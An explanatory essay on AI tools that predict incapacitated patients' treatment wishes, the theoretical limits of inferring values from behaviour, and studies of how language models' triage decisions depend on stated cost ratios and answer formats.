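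*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where such a forecast might help. S, a 26-year-old woman, survives a cardiac arrest, but lack of oxygen severely damages her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. Her doctors and family must decide whether to continue it or let her die. She left no advance directive, a document stating what treatment a person would want if they could no longer decide. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

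*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make an important decision when one comes up. Many have no advance directive, and the directives that exist are often too vague or cover a different situation. Doctors then usually ask a relative or another surrogate for a substituted judgement, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen, rather than choosing what the surrogate would want or thinks is best for the patient.

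### How well relatives guess

A patient in a coma can't confirm whether her husband has guessed her wishes correctly, so researchers test surrogates on hypothetical cases. They ask a patient who can still make her own decisions whether she would want, say, resuscitation if a stroke had left her in a coma from which she was unlikely to wake. They separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer, and compare the prediction with what she said.

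Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise 16 such studies, which put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Across 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than the next of kin, and in several studies physicians did worse than surrogates. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* covers studies in which surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one of these, however, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

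Whether 68% is a good score depends on how much patients differ. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Their surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have been right in 97.5% of cases. The researchers also calculated kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was only 0.18 for this question, and slightly below zero for a question about joining a clinical trial.

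### Predicting from similar people

If a stranger can do that well by knowing what most people want, a computer with detailed survey data might do better. Shalowitz and his colleagues' idea became the patient preference predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in detail in 2014. It would work like this:

1. Researchers survey a large, representative group of people. They record facts such as age, sex, education, religion and experience of illness, and ask which treatments each person would want in various situations.
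2. They work out which characteristics go with which preferences, and how strongly.
3. When a patient loses capacity and nobody knows her wishes, a clinician enters her characteristics and her medical situation.
4. The predictor estimates the probability that she would want the treatment.
5. Her doctors and relatives take the estimate into account.

Shalowitz and his colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease, who develops pneumonia. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, this is strong evidence that he would refuse them too.

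In 2007, the available data did not show how preferences varied with such characteristics, so the researchers tested a cruder rule. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

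The rule used no information about the individual patient, yet it was as accurate on average as people who knew the patient well. Many scenarios gave no exact prognosis, so the researchers had to use some discretion in classifying words like "unlikely". Equal average accuracy can also hide differences in which patients get the wrong treatment. In one American survey, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that follows the majority will always be wrong about the other 25%, whereas a daughter may know that her father is one of them.

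### Modelling one person

Earp and his colleagues want a predictor that could identify such people. Developers would make their personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, by fine-tuning a language model for one patient, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of text. The text could include her medical records, emails, blog posts and social media activity, as well as her answers to questions about treatment or her choices in games designed to reveal which trade-offs she would make. Ideally she would have agreed to this while she still could. Developers could give the more relevant material greater influence by training the model on it more times.

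Doctors or relatives could then ask the model which treatment she would want. It would also try to predict how sure she would be and how she would want the decision made, including how much say her family should have. A survey-based predictor might estimate that most young women like S would refuse further tube feeding, while a P4 might predict from S's own writing that she would want it to continue.

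Critics worry that a model trained on social media would learn a patient's public image, because people don't always reveal their real values online. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that people can also present a polished version of themselves in an advance directive, for instance by playing up their religious values. They add that developers could leave social media out of the training data.

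### What the tests measured

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, published in September 2025, describes the closest thing to a working predictor. Researchers trained three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on record, and the third added richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. The developers include Starke and Jox, who had earlier published a sharp critique of the P4.

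These models predicted what people said in a survey. Nobody appears to have tested a predictor against the choices of real patients who later lost capacity, and as of April 2026 Earp and his colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype of the P4. They suggest comparing predictions with the wishes that patients express shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. This test would be imperfect because a serious illness can change what someone wants.

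Tests of language models on related tasks have had mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, researchers showed GPT-4 28 treatment choices from each of 50 patients, involving trade-offs between survival, health limitations and cost, and asked it to predict 20 more. GPT-4 was right about 70% of the time, but the patients were synthetic, with answers generated from those of real people who had had cancer. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that accuracy of around 70% came from data in which preferences were similar. A model can do well on such data by learning what people generally want, without learning how individual patients differ.

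*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested individual differences more directly, although it asked about moral decisions affecting others rather than people's own care. Language models barely improved at predicting a person's decisions after seeing 20 examples of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same examples was right about 82% of the time in one version of the task and 76% in a version that allowed for indecision. The examples therefore contained plenty of information about the person that the language models did not use. A short questionnaire and a simple model might serve a patient better than a language model trained on her emails.

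Supporters of the P4 put more weight on an experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind simulated 1,052 people from a two-hour interview with each. Earp and his colleagues write that accuracy of "something like 85%" in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But participants in the experiment answered the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and the simulations matched their answers about 85% as well as the participants matched themselves, so 85% is not the share of answers the simulations got right. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the simulations would have been right about 68% of the time. Surrogates also scored about 68%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the questions were so different.

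The method also differed from the P4's. Marchegiani (2026) notes in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that each simulation was given the whole interview when it answered, whereas a P4 would have to learn from years of material through fine-tuning. She expects this to make the P4 less accurate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a set of experiments on language models that imitate particular people. In one experiment, the models predicted fewer than 60% of individual choices correctly.

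Doctors would need more than an accuracy figure to use any of these predictors. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance that S would refuse tube feeding. Stopping it then carries a 30% chance of letting her die against her wishes, and continuing it carries a 70% chance of keeping her alive against them. If the first error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as the second (0.7 divided by 0.3), her doctors should continue. The prediction doesn't determine how to weigh the two errors, though doctors might use a P4 to try to predict how S would have weighed them.

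### Whether the reasons have to be hers

The oldest complaint about the survey-based predictor is that it treats a patient as a representative of his group. Even if it correctly predicts that the man with Alzheimer's disease would refuse antibiotics, he would not refuse them because of other people's answers. On a strong version of this view, only considerations that the patient would have taken into account should influence a decision made for him.

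The P4 is partly a response to this complaint, because it would draw on the patient's own words. Starke and Jox objected that it would not understand the reasoning behind those words, and that it might fall back on whatever view was most common in its original training data. Earp and his colleagues regard the fallback as a technical problem that testing could reveal, and they doubt that understanding is necessary. If a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can respect that without knowing why. They also suggest that a P4 could cite evidence, such as an email from 1990 in which a man said he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. The man's relatives could then judge how seriously he had meant it.

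That seems right for a decision the patient has clearly addressed. In a new situation, his relatives would also need to know his reasons, just as a doctor needs to know why a pianist refused one drug before suggesting another.

### Evidence that relatives could read for themselves

Marchegiani's main objection is that if the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, relatives could simply read them, as they could the email from 1990. The P4 would then be unnecessary, and worse than the originals, because fine-tuning discards information about who the patient was talking to, when, and whether she was joking. If the records contain no such statements, the P4 will still produce an answer, perhaps in the patient's own style, but it will have filled the gap with patterns from other people. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and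 watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Such a model would be another survey-based predictor with less reliable data, and its answers would misleadingly seem personal to the patient.

She instead proposes a search tool called the Patient Preference Retriever. It would quote relevant statements from the patient's records, with dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The relatives would weigh the statements in consultation with the doctors.

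This would be easier to check than a P4, and much less likely to attribute to a patient views they never expressed. But the argument is weaker when the evidence consists of many faint hints. A hundred remarks about independence, pain and religion might together be strong evidence about S, even if none is decisive alone. Someone has to combine them, and the research that Meehl began suggests that people do this less well than formulas. Marchegiani could answer that hints become informative only through patterns learned from other people. That is also true when relatives interpret them, since they rely on their general knowledge of people to infer from a mother's fierce independence that she would hate a nursing home. Researchers could compare the two tools by giving some surrogates the retrieved statements and others a model's prediction, and seeing which group guesses better.

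### Earlier wishes and the present patient

Both tools estimate what the patient wanted in the past. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care are stable, but that about 30% of patients change them unpredictably. A model that had perfectly learned what someone wanted last year could therefore be wrong about what she would want now.

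Earp and his colleagues reply that relatives and advance directives have the same weakness, so a P4 should be compared with them rather than with certainty. A P4 could even be more up to date than an advance directive, since it could learn from the patient's last few weeks, while the directive might be many years old.

This answers the complaint about accuracy, but dementia raises a harder problem. In a hypothetical case, a retired teacher always said she would refuse antibiotics if she developed severe dementia. She now has it, and pneumonia as well, but until last week she seemed to enjoy music and her grandson's visits. A predictor could be right about what she wanted ten years ago without showing whether those wishes should decide her treatment now. Earp and his colleagues think carers should ask about a patient's present attitudes where they can, partly because those attitudes may deserve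 consideration in their own right. How much consideration they deserve is a moral question on which philosophers disagree.

### Choosing in advance

Funer and Hempeler would rather have fewer patients reach this point without having made their wishes known. In the usual order of priority, surrogates should first follow any wishes the patient expressed in advance. If there are none, they should work out what she would probably have wanted, and if there is no evidence of that, they should act in her best interests. Both kinds of predictor belong at the second level, however accurate they become.

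One reason is that an explicit statement is better evidence than an inference. The other comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that an advance directive is a patient's decision as well as evidence, and that her doctors should respect it as a decision. Similarly, a pollster would have no right to fill in a citizen's ballot even if he could predict her vote perfectly.

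Supporters of the P4 agree that a clear, recent directive is better, but they doubt that enough people will write one, since decades of encouragement have had limited success. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler accept that the record is mixed, but think digital tools could make planning easier and help people revise their choices.

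Both sides could accept a proposal that Earp and his colleagues take from their critics. While a patient is still well, a P4 could draft her directive, and she could then correct and approve it. The directive would then be her own decision, and her corrections would also show how accurate the model was. But she might approve whatever the draft contained. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* describes an organ donation study in which people were more likely to be donors if that was the default than if they had to opt in. A pre-filled directive could have the same effect, so it would be safer to ask for her own answers first.

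### What choices can't reveal about values

Predicting a choice is not the same as knowing the values behind it, and there is a theorem about the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who tries to work out what someone wants from what she does. People make mistakes, so the observer has to infer two things at once. One is the person's reward function, R, which says how much she values each action in each situation. The other is her planner, p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. Her policy, π, is what she does in every situation, so that

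p(R) = π

The observer sees only π. Suppose that Joan, who is 78 and has kidney failure, refuses dialysis. She would live for about 24 months with it and 10 months without it. Count each month without dialysis as worth 1 to her. Here are four accounts of her refusal:

| Account of Joan | Value of dialysis | Value of no dialysis | How she chooses | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prizes comfort, and a month on dialysis is worth 0.4 | 24 × 0.4 = 9.6 | 10 | Takes the higher value | No dialysis |
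| A month on dialysis is worth 0.9, but she thinks she would live only 11 months on it | 11 × 0.9 = 9.9 (really 21.6) | 10 | Takes the higher value, using a wrong figure | Dialysis |
| She values neither option | 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever doctors offer | Neither |
| Her values are the reverse of those in the first account | −9.6 | −10 | Takes the lower value | Dialysis |

A predictor that forecast Joan's refusal with complete confidence would be correct whichever of the four accounts was true. If a stroke then left her unable to decide, her daughter would want to know which account was true, because the first is a reason to respect the refusal and the second is a reason to doubt it.

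More evidence can rule out particular accounts. If a doctor had told Joan that she would probably live for 24 months on dialysis and she had changed her mind, the first account would have been wrong. If she had still refused, she might value comfort, or she might not have believed the doctor. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that more evidence never narrows the accounts to one. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, such as one that ignores the person's values and always produces the behaviour she shows. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so collecting more data would not help.

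The more surprising part of the theorem is that a search for the simplest explanation will tend to favour an absurd account, like the third or fourth, over a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any account that reproduces Joan's behaviour must contain enough information to do that, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of the behaviour. The third account is almost that short, since it adds only that she values nothing. A realistic account is longer because it has to describe both her values and her particular misunderstandings.

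Simplicity doesn't rule out the reversed account either. The fourth account only reverses Joan's values in the first account and how she acts on them. The two reversals cancel out, and they add very little to the program's length. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim only that their result holds for reasonable languages, and their argument for this is less formal than the rest.

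*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the theorem, compares this with physics. If two theories always make the same predictions, no observation can make one more likely relative to the other. This hardly matters in physics, because either theory can be used to make predictions. But Joan's daughter has to act on an account of her mother's values, and the accounts recommend different treatments.

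### Assumptions that help

People work out what others want all the time, so they must be making assumptions about others' values or reasoning that can't be deduced from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They see their result as a version of Hume's problem of getting from "is" to "ought".

Machine learning researchers often assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. This assumption excludes the reversed account, and random mistakes should average out over many choices. But Joan's mistake about survival, if she made one, was not random, because she would make it each time a doctor offered dialysis. With each choice, a model using this assumption would assign a higher probability to her hating the treatment.

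Specifying the errors that people are prone to helps more. Researchers have built models that infer a person's preferences while allowing for short-sighted planning, or for giving too much weight to the near future. A model of Joan could assume that she wanted what she would choose with the correct survival figures, and that she honestly reported her beliefs about them. Her doctor could then distinguish the first two accounts by asking how long she expected to live on dialysis. The question helps only because the model assumes that her answer is honest.

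Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. Nearly everyone would call misreading a leaflet about dialysis a mistake, but few would call preferring comfort one. A language model could probably learn this distinction from what people write. The theorem implies that machines and relatives both need assumptions they can't get from a patient's behaviour, but not that machines must be worse than relatives at understanding patients.

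The theorem matters more because Earp and his colleagues accept an argument by the bioethicist Ben Schwan that a P4 should do more than forecast choices. They think that if a patient always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles, her doctors should not withhold intravenous drugs once she is unconscious. A P4 should therefore look for treatment that fits her deeper values, even where this differs from what she would have chosen. To do that, it has to separate her values from her fears and errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann show to be impossible without further assumptions. Fear of needles is an easy case because most people would make the same assumption about it. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion because of a religious belief that her doctors think is false, they may disagree about whether the belief is an error or one of her deepest values.

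### Whether to follow a perfect prediction

Suppose a predictor could overcome these difficulties and establish that Joan prized comfort and would refuse dialysis. She might also have wanted her daughter to decide, whatever the daughter chose. A P4 is supposed to predict preferences about who decides, too. A perfect P4 could therefore predict both that Joan would refuse dialysis and that she would not want anyone to act on that prediction.

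Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey of 1,169 people in which about 79% said they would want a predictor to play a part in decisions if a car accident left them incapacitated, and 15% said they would not. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had experience of deciding for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea, but the interviews showed a strong feeling that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

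Greater accuracy might make it harder for relatives to decide in that way. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* suggests that surrogates and clinicians might be morally or even legally obliged to follow a very accurate P4, even when they thought something else was better for the patient. Earp and his colleagues reply that using it should be optional and people should remain responsible for the decision. They also see some benefit in disagreement, since a son who rejects the prediction may have to ask himself whether he is thinking of his father's wishes or his own grief.

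Rid and Wendler described three degrees of authority that a predictor could have. Its prediction could serve only as an aid to discussion, could stand unless the surrogate objected, or could stand unless there were compelling reasons to think it conflicted with the patient's values. More accurate predictions strengthen the case for giving the predictor more authority, but only for people who think the patient's own choice should prevail over her best interests and her family's wishes.

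Other patients may also have a claim to the same treatment. If a hospital has one free dialysis place and two patients who want it, even a perfect prediction of what each patient would choose doesn't determine who should get it.

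## The view that models should estimate and people set the priorities

Somebody has to weigh the claims of two patients who want the same dialysis place. One view is that people should do this weighing even when a model makes the forecasts. The argument goes like this:

1. Every treatment decision combines estimates of what will happen with weights for how good or bad each outcome would be.
2. Models often estimate better than people do, and records of what happened can show when they don't.
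3. No record can show that a weight was right, so its authority has to come from whoever is entitled to set it.
4. So models should supply the probabilities, while patients, clinicians or the public supply the weights.

Different people would set the weights for different decisions. A patient could weigh the risks of her own operation, the clinicians who run a triage line could agree on how much worse it is to miss an urgent case than to flag a non-urgent one, and a public body could decide how to share a limited budget.

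This arrangement would give supporters of better prediction most of what they want, since a hospital could still use the most accurate forecasts available. It also answers the complaint that no forecast implies an "ought", because people supply the missing premise. Two nurses who disagreed about a caller could also find out whether they disagreed about her risk or about the ratio.

### Value-flexible AI

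Researchers in medical decision-making began separating probabilities from utilities in the 1950s. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall applied a related idea to medical AI in *Computer knows best?* (2019). The paper discussed Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that specialists at a New York cancer centre had trained. The system classed treatments as recommended, worth considering or not recommended, and ranked them by disease-free survival. A patient who would give up a few months of life to avoid permanently numb hands would have seen the same ranking as one who wanted every possible month.

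McDougall objected that the ranking applied a priority the patient hadn't chosen, and that nothing prompted the patient or her doctor to notice this. She argued that the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, and not only her response to it when she and her doctor discuss the list. McDougall called for "value-flexible" systems that would rank the options by each patient's own goals. Designers had mostly tried to build in values that a whole community shares, which doesn't help when two patients with the same cancer want different things. Her argument was conceptual, and she left open how such a system would work in a clinic.

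By 2024, language models could take different positions on the same case depending on the role they were given. A review article on medical AI and human values in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described a 14-year-old boy who was short but not unusually so, and whose growth hormone was slightly low by some standards. OpenAI's GPT-4 responded to the case in three roles. As a hormone specialist, it wrote to the boy's insurer asking for treatment. As the insurer, it refused. As the boy's parents, it wrote him a kind letter discouraging treatment.

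The reviewers had asked for letters that took a side, at least from the specialist and the parents, so the letters aren't evidence of what GPT-4 would have recommended. But the specialist's letter presented the boy's bone age of 15 as a sign that time for treatment was running out, while the insurer's letter presented it as a sign that he was growing normally. Changing the role had changed the model's account of the facts as well as the priorities. That is a danger if people are to set the weights, because changing a weight must not change the probabilities.

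The review suggested learning from medical decision analysis, in which a doctor lists the possible outcomes and records each one's probability separately from its utility. Two years later, an experiment tested a similar approach with language models, using cases from a well-publicised failure.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it that month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Clinicians wrote 60 short cases covering 30 situations, each with and without measurements such as blood tests. The researchers presented every case in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, added a remark that might sway the answer, or mentioned an obstacle to getting care. The service had to answer each of the 960 requests with one of four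 letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

Three physicians had agreed on the right answers beforehand. In half the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring answers, and the main results exclude those cases. Of the remaining requests, 64 described a definite emergency. ChatGPT Health sent 31 of these patients (48%) to the emergency department and underrated the urgency of the other 33.

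The 64 requests cover only two conditions: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The researchers later added four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Requests | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 16 | 13 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements | 16 | 5 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
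| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis or torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

A referee of the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues pointed out that the model seemed to handle emergencies better than the headline implied. The referee also doubted that the researchers had really tested the model 960 times, since most of the variations barely affected the model's answers.

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's oxygen level was low and breathing test results were well below normal. ChatGPT Health often mentioned these problems but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, like the woman on the triage line. It seems to have detected some danger, but it may have underestimated how much, or its threshold for sending anyone to hospital may have been too high.

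### Separate questions for the estimate and the decision

Yamin and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, designed an experiment to tell these explanations apart. They gave six language models the same written cases, running each model at three settings for how much it reasoned before answering. In one conversation they asked for the probability that the patient needed the emergency department immediately, without mentioning costs or actions. In a separate conversation they asked only whether the patient should go, yes or no.

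Comparing the two sets of answers reveals an implied cost ratio. Suppose a model recommends hospital for nearly everyone to whom it gives a probability above 20%, and for almost nobody below that. It is behaving as though its threshold were 20%. If p* is the implied threshold, then the implied ratio r of the cost of a missed emergency to that of a needless referral is

r = (1 − p*) / p*

which here is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4:1. Real models are less tidy, so the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's decisions and took the break-even probability from it. This method needs no access to a model's internal workings. It also needs no correct answers, because it compares a model's decisions with its own estimates.

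The researchers did need correct answers to measure how well the models recognised emergencies, so they used 576 of the original 960 variants, including the 64 emergencies. They left out the 384 in which the physicians were unsure whether urgent care had to mean the emergency department. The models were very good at ranking emergencies above the other cases, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. On a larger set of 1,248 variants, which counted the uncertain cases as emergencies, the models still scored 0.88 to 0.94 at their high reasoning settings.

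When nobody stated any priorities, the models made quite different decisions. ChatGPT Health sent 48% of the emergencies to hospital, along with about 10% of the other patients. The other model families that the researchers highlighted sent 94% to 100% of the emergencies and 12% to 28% of the others. The models' implied ratios also varied widely, and changing a single model's reasoning setting could change its ratio. A hospital that adjusted this setting to save money might therefore change its triage policy without intending to.

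The researchers then told the models how much worse one error was than the other, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. Most models adjusted their decisions in the right direction. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. At 5:1 or 10:1, GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, referred roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital without making more needless referrals.

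These results support the proposal. The models could rank patients well and still make poor decisions, so better forecasting alone would not have fixed the problem. People could also change the decisions by stating their priorities, without any retraining.

### What a single ratio leaves unexplained

Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's failure reflects an unstated preference against needless referrals, but some of their results make this less certain.

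Judging by GPT-5-mini's probability estimates, the service should have caught more emergencies without raising more false alarms. The choice of threshold cannot explain this shortfall, because changing the threshold would only trade one kind of error for the other. The researchers suggest that the service may not have applied a consistent set of priorities. They could not check, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its exact instructions.

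The improvement in GPT-5-mini is also surprising because the model caught many more emergencies without raising more false alarms, which greater caution normally causes. This suggests that the prompt did more than change the model's priorities. The researchers describe their instructions as ordinary language, but the published prompt sets out a formal decision problem. It assigns a cost of 10 to one error and 1 to the other, describes the model as trained in decision analysis, and instructs it to minimise the expected cost. Some of the gain may have come from making the model compare its decision with its own estimate. An alternative prompt replaced the costs with the matching threshold and gave similar results, but it also told the model to judge the probability first. No prompt encouraged this kind of reasoning without stating either costs or a threshold, so the experiment can't separate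 the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the stated priorities. It also doesn't show how models would respond to a manager who wrote "when in doubt, send them in".

Poor calibration also makes the ratios harder to interpret. Suppose a model estimates a 4% risk for patients whose real risk is 20%, and refers anyone whose estimated risk is 4% or more. Its implied ratio is 24:1, which looks extremely cautious, but it refers people only when their real risk reaches 20%, as a nurse with a ratio of 4:1 would. Most of the models in the experiment were poorly calibrated, so their implied ratios don't directly show how cautious they would be with patients. This may help to explain why the service built on GPT-5-mini missed half the emergencies, even though all the default ratios that the researchers recovered from the models, including GPT-5-mini's, favoured safety at least moderately.

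The same decisions could come from low estimates and a cautious ratio, or from higher estimates and a less cautious one. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem in inferring a person's values from behaviour. Asking the model for its probability separately helps only if its decision relies on that figure. The models' decisions generally fit their stated probabilities and a single ratio in 80% to 100% of cases.

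Some models did not follow instructions well. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their thresholds when they answered without reasoning first. The Claude models changed theirs in the right direction but not by enough, especially when the stated ratio was extreme. A clinic that asked such a model for a 100:1 ratio would get a less extreme one, and would have to test the model to discover this.

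All of this evidence comes from written cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that real patients don't know which details matter, and that a model may know what to ask without being trained to ask it. Ramaswamy and colleagues expected tidy cases to make the task easier, so that models would do no better with real patients. They might do better, though, because a real patient can answer follow-up questions. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco, thinks that human clinicians are currently better at real-world triage. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he calls such situations the litmus test for these systems.

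### A rival diagnosis

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, blamed some of the failure on the test's answer format and examined how much it contributed. The original prompt required the service to choose a single letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

In an early experiment using the researchers' own asthma case, the answer format seemed to explain nearly all the errors. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. Two Claude models gave the right answer every time in both formats.

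The researchers then ran six models on the 60 original cases, and the pattern reversed. The table shows the results for all the cases and for the four that describe definite emergencies. "Patient's wording" means the researchers had the case rewritten as a patient might describe it, without adding or removing any facts.

| Case wording | Form of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies underrated |
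|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original letter format | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's wording | One letter | 84% | 21% |

Free answers now looked much worse for emergencies, but in the patient's wording, every underrated emergency had received the second most urgent rating. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, for example, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two of the six models also acted as judges. They had to reduce each answer to one letter, and often chose the one for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. About 60% of all free answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report.

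Whether such advice is a mistake is partly a medical question. A physician on the team judged two sampled answers of this kind appropriate and safe, and did not agree that the asthma case had to be an emergency. Other clinicians have been stricter. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a patient with heart disease who asked whether chest tightness might be anxiety. The model said it probably was, then listed symptoms that should send the patient to hospital. Clinicians counted this as a triage mistake because the emergency advice was conditional and came second. A frightened patient might stop reading after being told the symptoms fit anxiety.

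Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer claim that natural conversation restores performance, as they did in an earlier version of their paper. They also acknowledge that, because each format produces a new answer, they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring.

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, a companion study of three small open models, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. The classifiers' AUROCs fell from 0.95–1.00 while the model was processing the description to 0.53–0.87 just before it chose a letter, meaning that urgency had become harder to detect. These results show that the information was present, but they don't show that the model used it. When the researchers altered the activity associated with the format in one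 of the models, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

On both diagnoses, a model can register how urgent a case is and still give the wrong answer. One attributes the error to unstated priorities and the other to the form of the answer, and both could easily be right. Yamin and colleagues asked for every decision as a yes or no, so the ratios they recovered may partly reflect that format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues never stated a cost ratio, so their models had to guess how cautious to be. A better test would be to state several ratios in each format and check whether the implied ratios stayed the same. Until someone runs it, a clinic can't assume that a ratio measured with yes-or-no questions will hold in an open conversation.

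### Acting when the weights are disputed

People can use a model's estimates without agreeing on exactly how much worse one error is than another. Suppose the staff of a triage line agree only that a missed emergency is between five and ten times as bad as a needless referral. The probability of an emergency that justifies a referral is then somewhere between about 9% and 17%.

| Caller's risk | At 5:1 | At 10:1 |
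|---|---|---|
| 5% | stays at home | stays at home |
| 12% | stays at home | goes to hospital |
| 30% | goes to hospital | goes to hospital |

Whichever ratio in the range is right, a caller with a 30% risk should go to hospital and one with a 5% risk should stay at home. The dispute matters only for callers whose risk falls between the two thresholds, such as the breathless woman at 12%. Staff could use the model's estimate to decide the other cases and spend their time on these callers.

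More information can sometimes settle what to do even when people still disagree about values. Suppose the nurse asks the woman whether one of her legs is swollen, which can be a sign of a clot. Of 1,000 callers with a 12% risk, suppose 316 say yes and turn out to have a 25% risk, while the other 684 have a 6% risk. The nurses would still disagree about the ratio, but they would all send the first group to hospital and keep the second at home. At 5:1, the best policy without the question causes 600 units of harm, and asking it reduces that to about 440. At 10:1, the harm falls from 880 units to about 650.

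If no further question helps, the staff could compromise by choosing the option that would do the least extra harm if they turned out to have used the wrong ratio. For 1,000 callers at 12%, sending everyone to hospital does 280 units of extra harm if 5:1 is right, and keeping everyone at home does 320 if 10:1 is right, so this rule narrowly favours hospital. It gives the same answers as using the midpoint, 7.5:1, which has a threshold of about 11.8%.

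But staff can manipulate a midpoint. A nurse who privately favours 10:1 could insist on 20:1, which would move the midpoint to 12.5:1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. The rule also gives the people at either end equal influence, even if 19 of the 20 staff favour 5:1, so choosing how to compromise involves judging whose views should count.

### Who sets the weights

Yamin and colleagues point out that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic, a parent at midnight and an organisation paying for care may reasonably prefer different ratios. McDougall's answer, that the ratio should be the patient's, seems right for treatment that mainly affects the patient. It works less well for triage. If every anxious caller could choose 100:1, the triage line would send in almost anyone with a risk above 1%, and people with real emergencies would wait longer for an ambulance.

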